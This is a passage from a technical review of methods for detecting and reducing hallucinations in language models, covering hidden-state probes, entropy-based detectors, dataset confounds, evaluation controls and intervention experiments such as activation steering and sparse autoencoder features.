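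The probe computes *p* at each token with the formula given earlier, and a detail's score is the highest *p* among its tokens. Using the maximum suits a phrase such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues first trained the probe to flag every token of a false detail, then gradually shifted the training objective to flagging at least one.

They also tried a stronger version that adds small trainable components, called adapters, to the model's layers. Unlike an ordinary probe, adapters can change what the model writes. In one configuration, a judge preferred the altered Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the original's only 36% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions removed this damage with almost no loss in detection performance.

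The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first three methods use only the model's outputs.

| | Long answers on general topics | Long medical answers | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The probes were not trained on the medical conversations in this test, so their steady performance there is encouraging. The trivia scores are probably inflated, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. The ordinary probe also didn't lead in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, it scored 0.92, below token entropy's 0.94.

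An AUROC of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. On general topics, the probe with adapters catches 72% of false details when it is set to flag 10% of true ones as well. In an answer with 80 true details and 20 false ones, it would flag about 14 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones. More than a third of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss about 6 false details. More elaborate probes may do better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that neural networks beat ordinary probes at this token-by-token task, although using neural networks made no difference in Lee and colleagues' tests on whole supplied answers.

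### Detectors that use only the output

Token entropy, like perplexity, uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Both measures can be high when the model is uncertain only about wording, not about facts. For example, a model might split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even though both answers name the same city.

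Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by comparing meanings. The model answers the same question several times, and another model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls in group *i*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Ten answers that all mean Paris give an entropy of 0. If five name Portland, three Boston and two Denver, the entropy is about 1.03, a sign that the model may be guessing. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before each detail and had the model continue it ten times.

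Self-consistency is simpler and measures how often the sampled answers agree, which would be 50% in the Portland example. Both methods miss errors that a model repeats every time. If it always replies that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, its semantic entropy is 0 and its self-consistency is 100%. A probe might catch such an error if the hidden states differ from those that produce a correct answer.

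Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer is right. Obeso and colleagues did this with both Llama models and got AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. The comparison favours probes, because they learn from thousands of labelled examples. But when Obeso and colleagues used labelled examples to train the models to judge their own sentences, the results barely improved. The labels alone therefore can't explain the gap, and the hidden states seem to contain information that the models' answers don't fully reflect.

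Another option is to ask a stronger model whether each sentence is true. GPT-4 correctly judged 84% of the 245 sentences that OPT wrote for Azaria and Mitchell, while their best probe was right on 71% even after they adjusted its threshold. Asking a stronger model may be better for someone who only wants to catch errors, but GPT-4's answers reflect what GPT-4 has learned, so they provide no evidence about OPT's internal states.

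Some comparisons make methods that use only a model's output look much worse than they are. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for probes and at most 0.541 for sampling-based methods. The test supplied one true and one false answer to each prompt. The probes read the hidden state at the end of a supplied answer, while the sampling methods had the model write new answers and never used the supplied ones. The sampling methods therefore could not have told the true answer from the false one, as Aiersilan acknowledges. The two kinds of method can be compared fairly only on answers the model wrote itself.

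A probe takes less compute to run than these alternatives because it uses numbers the model has already computed, while semantic entropy requires the model to generate perhaps ten extra answers. A probe can also score each token and distinguish between two answers to the same question. But it needs labelled data and access to the hidden states, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### What a successful probe shows

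If a probe predicts errors on new questions well above chance, the hidden states contain information related to correctness that the probe can read. Grading the model's answers could not have shown this. However, Aiersilan notes that the information probes reveal is "present, but not necessarily used".

A probe may predict errors from information that only correlates with correctness. Suppose a model's states record how common a name is, and the model makes most of its errors on rare names. A probe could then predict errors accurately from the name's rarity, even if nothing in the model represented whether its answer was right. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model also detected hallucinations in text by other models, with an AUROC usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. At least part of what the probe reads must therefore come from the text and the reading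 model's general knowledge, not from any trace of how the other model produced its answer.

Reading correctness from a hidden state with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. Researchers choose the probe's weights, and the model's later layers may not use the direction those weights pick out. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the state along that direction and see whether the output changes.

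An ordinary probe doesn't change the model's outputs, so it can reduce hallucination only if something acts on its score. Obeso and colleagues used the version of the probe with adapters in a system that stops Llama-3.3-70B and substitutes an abstention as soon as any token scores above 0.5. On SimpleQA, the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and the share of attempts that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%.

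| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21% | 10% |
| Wrong | 55% | 9% |
| Abstained | 24% | 81% |
| Hallucination rate | 70% | 10% |

The system removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. Removing the same number of answers at random would have cut 75% of each, so the probe was clearly selective. But the gain comes entirely from abstaining, and Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too large for practical use. To show that the hidden states were worth reading, the system would also have to beat a token-entropy cut-off that answers the same share of questions.

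Suppose developers train a model to hallucinate less and use a probe to find out what changed. If wrong answers halve while the probe's AUROC stays at 0.85, the developers may have trained the model to use information that its hidden states already contained. If the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88, that information may have become easier to read. But the trained model also gives different answers and abstains on different questions, so its remaining errors might simply be easier to spot. The developers can remove the difference in answers by giving both versions the same answers to read and fitting a new probe to each. A higher AUROC for the trained version would then be evidence that its hidden states had changed, but that change might not affect how often the model states something false.

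## How far probe results can be trusted

A probe can separate hallucinations from correct answers very well on one dataset and poorly on another. In the first dataset, the false answers may be worded differently from the true ones, or most of the errors may concern obscure people. A probe that picks up either pattern gets a high AUROC without detecting whether an answer is true, and it fails wherever the pattern is missing. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 argue that this happens often, and one from November 2026 reports some success in preventing it.

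### False answers that look different

The false answers in a supplied-answer test have to be written for it, and their wording may reveal that they are false. ChatGPT generated the answers in HaluEval, one of the most widely used datasets. To find out how much the wording reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared the words of each false answer with those of the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. Without using a language model's hidden states, this comparison reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

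They also ran 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors on 11 other models. Their probe, DRIFT, reads how the hidden states change between four of the upper layers. It scored 0.96 on the answers supplied with HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions.

Most of the 0.96 therefore seems to come from the way the dataset was built. Some of the drop may instead occur because a model's own mistakes are probably harder to spot than mistakes ChatGPT made up on request. The text comparison also uses the reference answer, which no detector would have in practice, so its 0.98 doesn't prove that probes rely on wording. Azaria and Mitchell's older probe scored just 0.54 on the same supplied answers, so it evidently didn't pick up the clue in the text.

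Probes did better on HaluBench, which has questions from several fields. DRIFT and the older probe both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. Most detectors that need no labelled examples scored below 0.70. The text comparison reached 0.77, so wording helps considerably in detecting hallucinations on HaluBench too, but the probes scored 0.14 higher.

Results on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, are harder to interpret. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their main table also contains a 0.78 and a 0.39. The 0.78 is for a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers. If the test used the 100 answers they held out, guessing would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of such tests. Chance could then explain the 0.39 but not the 0.78,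 which is either a success that they overlooked or a mistake in the table. Other figures in the paper also conflict. For example, DRIFT's score on the medical dataset is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. The paper's large differences are therefore more trustworthy than its exact numbers.

RAGTruth probably tests models on other models' answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat it as a test on a model's own answers. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, list the six models whose answers people labelled for RAGTruth. None of the six, which include GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, is among the 12 models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. So Llama-3.3-70B must have read answers from other models, unless the labels belong to the wrong text. A score near 0.5 on such answers is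 weak evidence about whether a model's hidden states reveal its own errors.

### Two very different scores on TruthfulQA

Two studies report very different probe scores on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues, whose logistic regression averaged 0.952 over three datasets, report about 0.94. The best probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.75 on the same questions, only 0.06 above their text comparison. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, because both teams also tested the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and their best scores on it were about 0.95 and 0.66 respectively.

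Several other differences between the studies are too small to explain the gap in their results. Lee and colleagues used a strong penalty on large weights, but a much weaker one lowered their score by only 0.02. They still scored 0.88 when they chose a layer at random. They also had more training data, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that their own probes hardly improved beyond 250 labelled examples.

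How each team divided its data may matter more. Lee and colleagues used 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about five per question. They divided the answers into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used one true and one false answer per question, 1,634 in all, and trained on 80% of them. Sharma and colleagues kept all the answers to a question together, in either the training set or the test set, but neither of the other two papers reports doing this.

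If answers to the same question were split between the training and test sets, the score with five answers per question would be too high and the score with two would be too low. Among five answers, several true ones may say nearly the same thing, such as "Nothing happens" and "Nothing in particular happens", so a probe trained on one could label the other correctly just from the wording. Under a random split, more than 99% of test answers would have at least one of the other four answers to their question in the training set. With two answers per question, the labels are always opposite, so a probe that linked the question to the label from training would get the other answer wrong.

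One odd result suggests that true and false answers to the same question were split between the training and test sets. The probe that measures variation across sampled answers scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, far worse than guessing. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that models repeat popular myths with confidence, so their internal states vary less when they are wrong, the reverse of the usual pattern. But they trained this probe on TruthfulQA, so it should have learned the reversed pattern. More likely, the sampled answers depend only on the question, so the probe gets the same input for the true answer and the false one. It would then wrongly give the answer in the test set the label it learned for the answer in the training set.

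So 0.94 is probably too high and 0.75 may be too low. Either team could check by rerunning its test with each question's answers kept together.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

Even on a well-built test, a probe may respond to how familiar a name is rather than to whether the answer is right. Cheang and colleagues tested for this with the two kinds of error described earlier. Associated errors come from a learned link, like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, and unassociated errors don't, like "Portland" for Brenda Johnston's. They asked two open models for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They labelled an error associated if blocking attention from the person's name changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated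 errors.

They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, always against correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
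| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The first three detectors, which are probes, scored 0.91 to 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones. Including the last two detectors widens the ranges to 0.86 to 0.93 and 0.48 to 0.69. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree gave a similar gap, 0.84 against 0.62.

As the last row shows, a person's Wikipedia page views can be used to detect unassociated errors almost as well as the best probe. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 may therefore be detecting little more than whether the model has heard of the person. Page views are useless for detecting associated errors, but the best probe still has an AUROC of 0.69. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about whether a recalled answer is right, but not enough to rely on.

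Cheang and colleagues found the same gap when they trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to associated errors and keep answering 1,000 it had got right. The model then refused only 33% of new prompts that led to associated errors, compared with 82% for unassociated errors. They argue that the hidden states behind associated errors have too little in common for the model to learn a general rule. That is plausible, but they trained for only one pass over 2,000 examples, and more training might have raised the refusal rate.

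Their sorting method makes part of this finding circular. They count an error as associated only if the output depends on the person's name more than the average correct answer does. We should therefore expect associated errors to resemble correct answers in how strongly they depend on the name, and a probe reading attention to the name to pick out the unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention experiments. They cite, as independent evidence, similar results from altering the hidden states at the name and at the last token. But information about the name reaches the last token through attention, so those results aren't fully independent.

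The weak detection of associated errors is a real finding, because sorting answers by the size of a shift did not prevent a probe from finding some other sign that an answer was false. Page views also provide outside evidence. Associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least-viewed people and 14% of answers about the most-viewed, so they are most common for the people users are most likely to ask about.

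### How the mix of errors changes a probe's score

A probe's overall AUROC depends on how many errors of each kind the dataset contains. Because AUROC compares pairs, the overall figure is an average of the figures for the two kinds, weighted by their share of the errors. Suppose a probe scores 0.6 on associated errors and 0.9 on unassociated ones. In the full LLaMA-3-8B dataset, 16% of errors are associated, and the overall AUROC is

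0.16 × 0.6 + 0.84 × 0.9 ≈ 0.85.

For the most-viewed people, 14% of all answers are associated errors and 34% are unassociated errors, so 29% of the errors are associated. The AUROC drops to 0.29 × 0.6 + 0.71 × 0.9 ≈ 0.81. For the least-viewed people, where almost every error is unassociated, it is about 0.90. The probe's ability to detect each kind of error is the same in all three cases. Two papers could therefore report quite different scores for the same probe because one used questions about celebrities and the other used questions about minor officials.

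The mix of errors can also change when a method removes some of them. At the refusal rates Cheang and colleagues measured, training the model to refuse questions that lead to unassociated errors would leave about 1,330 of these errors and 1,010 associated ones. The associated share would rise from 16% to 43%, and the probe's AUROC would fall from 0.85 to 0.77. Someone comparing the model before and after this training might conclude that its hidden states had become less informative, when the training had only removed errors that were easy for the probe to detect. Reporting the probe's results separately for each kind of error would prevent this mistake.

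### Probes on unfamiliar data

RAGTruth shows how a probe can do well on a dataset by learning which task each response comes from. The dataset combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from details given in JSON, a structured data format. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. They found that a rule flagging every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. This was about the same as the 0.70 of Azaria and Mitchell's probe and only slightly below the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that combines attention with other internal signals.

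ReDeEP's results on individual tasks were much worse. The version that scored 0.73 overall scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. The overall score can be higher than all three because many of the pairs it counts compare a false business description with a correct answer or summary, and a detector can rank those correctly by identifying the task. The task is easy to identify from the hidden states. A probe that Dubanowska and colleagues trained to recognise prompts containing JSON was right every time.

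Within single tasks, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.64 to 0.69, so it detected some signal beyond which task an answer came from. That signal was stronger than most of what Hussain and Kantarcioglu found in RAGTruth, possibly because here the model had written the answers itself. But the signal did not carry over to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained the logistic regression on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, it scored 0.51. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.55.

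Other teams have found similar results. DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench when trained on HaluEval, but only 0.33 when trained on the medical dataset. In the second case, it usually ranked correct answers as more suspicious than false ones. Lee and colleagues' probes averaged 0.93 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but only 0.70 on a new one, even when given 500 labelled examples from it. In 2025, Giovanni Servedio and colleagues built more plausible false statements than Azaria and Mitchell's, as well as a set of true and false answers written by the models. They confirmed part of the earlier findings, but probes still had difficulty with the models' own answers.

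A probe may fail on new data because the hidden states store the relevant information in a different direction, in which case a new probe trained on that data would work. It may also fail because the hidden states lack the information, and then retraining would not help. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested for missing information by training new probes on rewritten true and false statements. They added typos, negated the statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish.

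For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Their scores fell steadily as the rewritten text became less like ordinary writing, measured by the probability the model assigned to it. The same decline occurred on three other datasets, in all four model families, and even on questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form. Larger Llama models were no more robust than small ones, and perhaps less so.

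Haller and colleagues conclude that models store facts in a shallow way that depends on familiar wording. Some of the decline could have a simpler cause, since enough typos can make a name unreadable and automatic translation can change a sentence's meaning. These were also supplied-answer tests. A model's own answers are, almost by definition, text it assigns high probability, so a probe that reads them would rarely encounter wording this strange. The problem is more likely to arise when the user's question is full of typos or in a language the model handles badly.

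### Labels that balance out length and style

If probes fail on new data because they have learned accidental features of one dataset, removing those features from the training labels should help. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, using answers written by three small models. They made two copies of each answer, added the word "True" to one and "False" to the other, and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right.

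| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "True" added | Right | Not right |
| "False" added | Not right | Right |

If the model's wrong answers tend to be long, a probe could do well under ordinary labels just by flagging long answers. Here every answer appears once with each label, so the label can't be predicted from the answer's length, style or topic, or from the difficulty of the question. The added word alone doesn't predict the label either, because it is right half the time.

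Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA questions and tested them, without further training, on questions from HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about little-known subjects. They had the models write new answers to the HaluEval questions instead of using the supplied ones. The table compares their probes with ordinary probes that read the end of the answer with no word added.

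| AUROC | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, balanced labels | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2b, ordinary labels | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, balanced labels | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary labels | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, balanced labels | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary labels | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on the balanced labels scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, and did better than probes trained on ordinary labels in five of the six tests on new datasets. For Gemma and Llama, they did worse on TriviaQA, the dataset used for training. This pattern would be expected if ordinary probes rely partly on quirks of their training set.

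The balancing doesn't completely rule out the use of length, because a neural network can combine an answer's length with the added word. Suppose 80% of long answers are wrong and 80% of short ones are correct. A probe could predict that the word is right whenever it is "False" after a long answer or "True" after a short one. This rule would succeed 80% of the time, as often as a rule based on length alone would under ordinary labels. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may do something like this.

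A linear probe can't combine two separate features this way unless the model has already combined them in its hidden states. The type of linear probe that performed best on TriviaQA scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. These scores are lower, but they are better evidence that something other than length carries over between datasets.

The improvement over ordinary probes may also arise because reading "True" or "False" after an answer causes the model to compute whether the word fits, which would put more information about correctness at that token. Training an ordinary probe at the same token could separate this effect from that of the labels, but Bhandari and colleagues leave this for future work. They also tested the two kinds of probe on different numbers of examples. On PopQA, for example, the Llama probe with balanced labels had 1,420 and the ordinary one had 2,883,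 so small differences between the two kinds' results mean little.

The PopQA labels have a flaw too. About 22% of Llama's PopQA replies were requests for clarification, for example because several people shared a name. The automatic grader marked these replies wrong, although they are not hallucinations. Such replies are nearly absent from TriviaQA. Bhandari and colleagues think they may have lowered the scores on PopQA, but they could also have raised Llama's score if they were easy for its probe to recognise.

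Some information about correctness seems to carry over from one set of trivia questions to another, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the earlier studies, but the signal is weak. At an AUROC of 0.65, a probe scores a random correct answer as more likely to be a hallucination than a random hallucinated one about a third of the time. It is also unclear whether the result extends to larger models, long answers or answers based on documents.

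### Controls for a probe result

Researchers should compare a probe with a baseline that uses only the text. They can train a simple classifier on the wording of the questions and answers, without the reference answers, and test it on the same split as the probe. They should also test any single feature that might predict errors, such as the length of the answer, the type of task or the subject's page views. Lee and colleagues report that length alone scored only 0.51 to 0.61 on their three datasets, and that adjusting for it changed their probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. Length is therefore unlikely to explain their results, but other differences in wording remain untested. The baseline classifier should be fairly small, since a large language model may score well because it has learned the answers.

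Shuffling the labels shows what a probe would score by chance, but some versions of this check reveal very little. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the labels of their test answers 30 times and report an average AUROC of about 0.50, but the average would be close to 0.50 for any probe. The spread of the shuffled scores is more useful. Bhandari and colleagues shuffled 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled score was at least as high as the real one.

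Neither version can detect similar answers on both sides of a split. Lee and colleagues tested their method with random labels and got 0.500, but this check also misses the problem if each answer gets its own random label. A better check would be to reverse all the labels for a randomly chosen half of the questions, in both the training and test sets, and retrain the probe. Truth would no longer predict the labels, but the probe could still predict them by recognising wording from the training answers. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 would therefore show that information was leaking across the split.

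The main result should come from answers the model generates itself, because a probe that works on supplied answers may not work on these, as in the pilot by Lee and colleagues. The grader should separate abstentions and requests for clarification from false answers. If the researchers can also sort the errors by how much the model depends on the subject, readers can see whether the probe detects anything besides unfamiliar names.

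Finally, the probe should be tested on a dataset that wasn't used to train it or to choose its layer and other settings. Detectors that don't train on labelled examples need this check too. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on Dolly, another set of answers based on documents, and it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly but 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. They also recommend testing whether a probe handles negation, for example whether a probe that rates "Paris is in France" as true rates "Paris is not in France" as false. They recommend this because Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on negated versions of its own training sentences.

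## Experiments that intervene on a model's internals

Even when a probe passes all these checks, researchers have to change the hidden state to find out whether the model uses the information the probe detects. These changes have made models invent facts about people they would otherwise decline to discuss, and have doubled one model's score on TruthfulQA. They have also had side effects. In addition, changing a component may alter a behaviour even if that component doesn't normally cause it.

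### Why changing a state is stronger evidence than reading it

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers that both record how familiar a name is, so that a famous name gives (5, 5) and an obscure one gives (1, 1). Later layers use only the first number to determine whether the model answers or abstains. A probe that reads the second number predicts abstentions perfectly, but raising that number from 1 to 5 for an obscure name doesn't change the output. Raising the first number makes the model answer. Both numbers predict abstentions equally well, so only an intervention can show which one affects the output.

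Interventions also avoid most of the confounds that affect probes, because the same prompt goes through the model twice, once normally and once with the change.

### Five operations

In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used it on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They ran a prompt about a song the model knew and saved the hidden states. They then ran a prompt about an unknown song, swapped in one of the saved states, and ran the remaining layers. Suppose the model's score for the right answer is 4 points above its score for a wrong one in the first run, and 1 point below it in the second. If the right answer is 3 points ahead after the swap, that one state has restored 4 of the 5 points lost, or 80%. Repeating the swap at other layers and tokens revealed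 much the same route through the layers as in the earlier example of Obama's birthplace.

Researchers block attention to a word by setting to zero the weight that later tokens give it, so that the word's hidden states can't influence anything after it. Cheang and colleagues used this method to sort errors.

The next two operations change a hidden state *h* along a direction *d*. Removing the direction subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *d*, which gives *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*. Steering adds a multiple of *d*, which gives *h* + *αd*, where *α* is the strength. If *h* = (2, 3) and *d* = (1, 0), removing the direction gives (0, 3), and steering with a strength of 4 gives (6, 3).

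Researchers can also silence neurons. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Each neuron in this network computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it and adds the result to the hidden state. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and the fixed list (1, 2) adds (3, 6). Silencing the neuron sets its activation to zero, so it adds nothing.

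Any large change can disturb a model, so a good experiment includes a control, such as steering in a random direction or silencing random neurons in the same layers. If the control has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the chosen component.

### Steering attention heads towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential experiment, steered LLaMA-7B and two chatbots built from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. It intervened on attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention operation in each layer. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them.

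Li and colleagues fed the model true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and trained a separate probe on each head's output. Many of these probes were no better than guessing, but the best classified 83% of answers correctly. The researchers chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, they found the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. As the model generated each token of a new answer, they shifted each chosen head's output along its direction by 15 or 20 standard deviations.

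The table below shows perplexity on ordinary web text, so a rise means the model has become worse at predicting that text. The perplexity and the share of informative answers are calculated from the published figures.

| | Truthful | Informative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32% → 49% | 97% → 89% | 9 → 12 |
| Alpaca | 33% → 67% | 99% → 98% | 13 → 19 |
| Vicuna | 56% → 89% | 93% → 84% | 14 → 29 |

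TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so some of the gain comes from more uninformative replies. If all such replies count as truthful, they account for about 8 of LLaMA-7B's 17 points and 9 of Vicuna's 33, but only 2 of Alpaca's 34. Alpaca's improvement is therefore mostly real, at least on these questions. Steering also raised perplexity considerably, and doubled it for Vicuna. On LLaMA-7B, the simpler method of putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than steering. It raised the share of replies that were both truthful and informative from 30.5% to 49.5%, while steering raised it to 43.5%.

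In a separate comparison, a random direction, used as a control, raised that share by less than 1 point, while the difference between averages raised it by 12 points. The direction given by the probes' weights raised it by only 4 points. Lee and colleagues found the opposite order for detection, where a fitted probe clearly beat the difference between averages. A probe's weights can include corrections for unrelated factors, which help in reading a state but may be of little use for changing it. So the best direction for detecting hallucinations is not necessarily the best one for reducing them, even when the hidden states do affect the output.

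Li and colleagues also tried the same directions on other datasets. On questions that people had typed into Google, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3%. The model was scored as correct if it gave the true answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4, so guessing at random would get 50%. It didn't write any answers itself. The result suggests that steering did no harm on these questions, but it is weak evidence that the model would hallucinate less when answering them.

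### Features for known and unknown names

Li and colleagues added the same shift for every question, but for a model to abstain selectively, its internal state must differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a difference with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands. The directions in the dictionary are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.

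The researchers asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they searched for features that, in all four categories, were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. The best unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, while the best known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine".

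To test whether these features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model abstained on nearly all of them when they turned up the unknown-entity feature, but only slightly less often than normal when they turned up the known-entity feature. It normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when they turned up the known-entity feature.

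The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, and steering this strong might produce abstentions through a mechanism the model never normally uses. The researchers got better evidence by editing the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. Abstentions fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally relies on this direction when it abstains.

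The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in the upper layers normally give more weight to a known name than to an unknown one. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for known names, and turning up the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature therefore seems to interfere with recall as well as prompting the model to abstain.

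Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default and lead the model to decline to answer. When a question names a well-known person, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature suppresses these features and the model answers. When the question names Michael Batkin, a made-up person, the features stay active and the model declines to answer. When researchers activated the known-answer features or suppressed the "can't answer" features, Claude replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

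The mechanism can also fail without any intervention. If Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the "known entities" feature may still switch off the default, and the model then invents an answer. This could explain why models in HalluHard were more likely to hallucinate about obscure real papers and artworks than about nonexistent ones.

In both studies, recognising a name affected whether the model abstained, but the interventions that changed this differed. In Claude, activating the known-answer features was enough to make it invent an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, turning up the known-entity feature had little effect, while removing the unknown-entity direction had a much larger one. The models may have learned different mechanisms, or the tools may have revealed different parts of the same one. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the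 computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

In either case, a model can recognise a name and still recall the wrong fact, so a training method that improved this mechanism might not fix errors such as answering "Chicago" when asked for Obama's birthplace.

### Blocking attention to the question

Researchers can also intervene to find out where a probe gets its information. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read a model's hidden state at its answer to a question, such as "Columbia" in response to "What is the capital of South Carolina?" They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe reads, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

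They did this with 12 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. The verdict changed for some answers, which they call question-anchored, and stayed the same for others, which they call answer-anchored. Blocking randomly chosen words in the question made almost no difference.

Sorting answers by whether the probe's verdict changes guarantees two groups, so the sorting alone is not evidence of two pathways. Luo and colleagues have some independent evidence. Before blocking anything, they estimated how much each verdict depended on attention to the question. The estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. They also made correct answers wrong by replacing the key words in each question with those of another question. The verdict changed far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. When they deleted the question,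 the verdicts on the answer-anchored ones barely changed.

Question-anchored answers were also more accurate and were about better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that models rely on the question when they have the relevant knowledge, and on the answer alone when they don't. But the way the answers were sorted could produce part of this pattern. If blocking the question made the probe classify every answer as a hallucination, only verdicts of "correct" would change, so the question-anchored group would contain mostly correct answers. Comparing accuracy only among answers that began with the same verdict would remove this problem.

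These interventions changed the probe's output for a finished answer but left the answer unchanged, so they explain how a probe can detect hallucinations but not why the model hallucinates. They are still useful to anyone who cites a probe's AUROC as evidence that training has changed the information a model stores. If the probe's output stays the same without the question, it can't depend on whether the answer fits the question. It may depend on how plausible or typical the answer looks by itself.

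### A few neurons or a signal spread across many?

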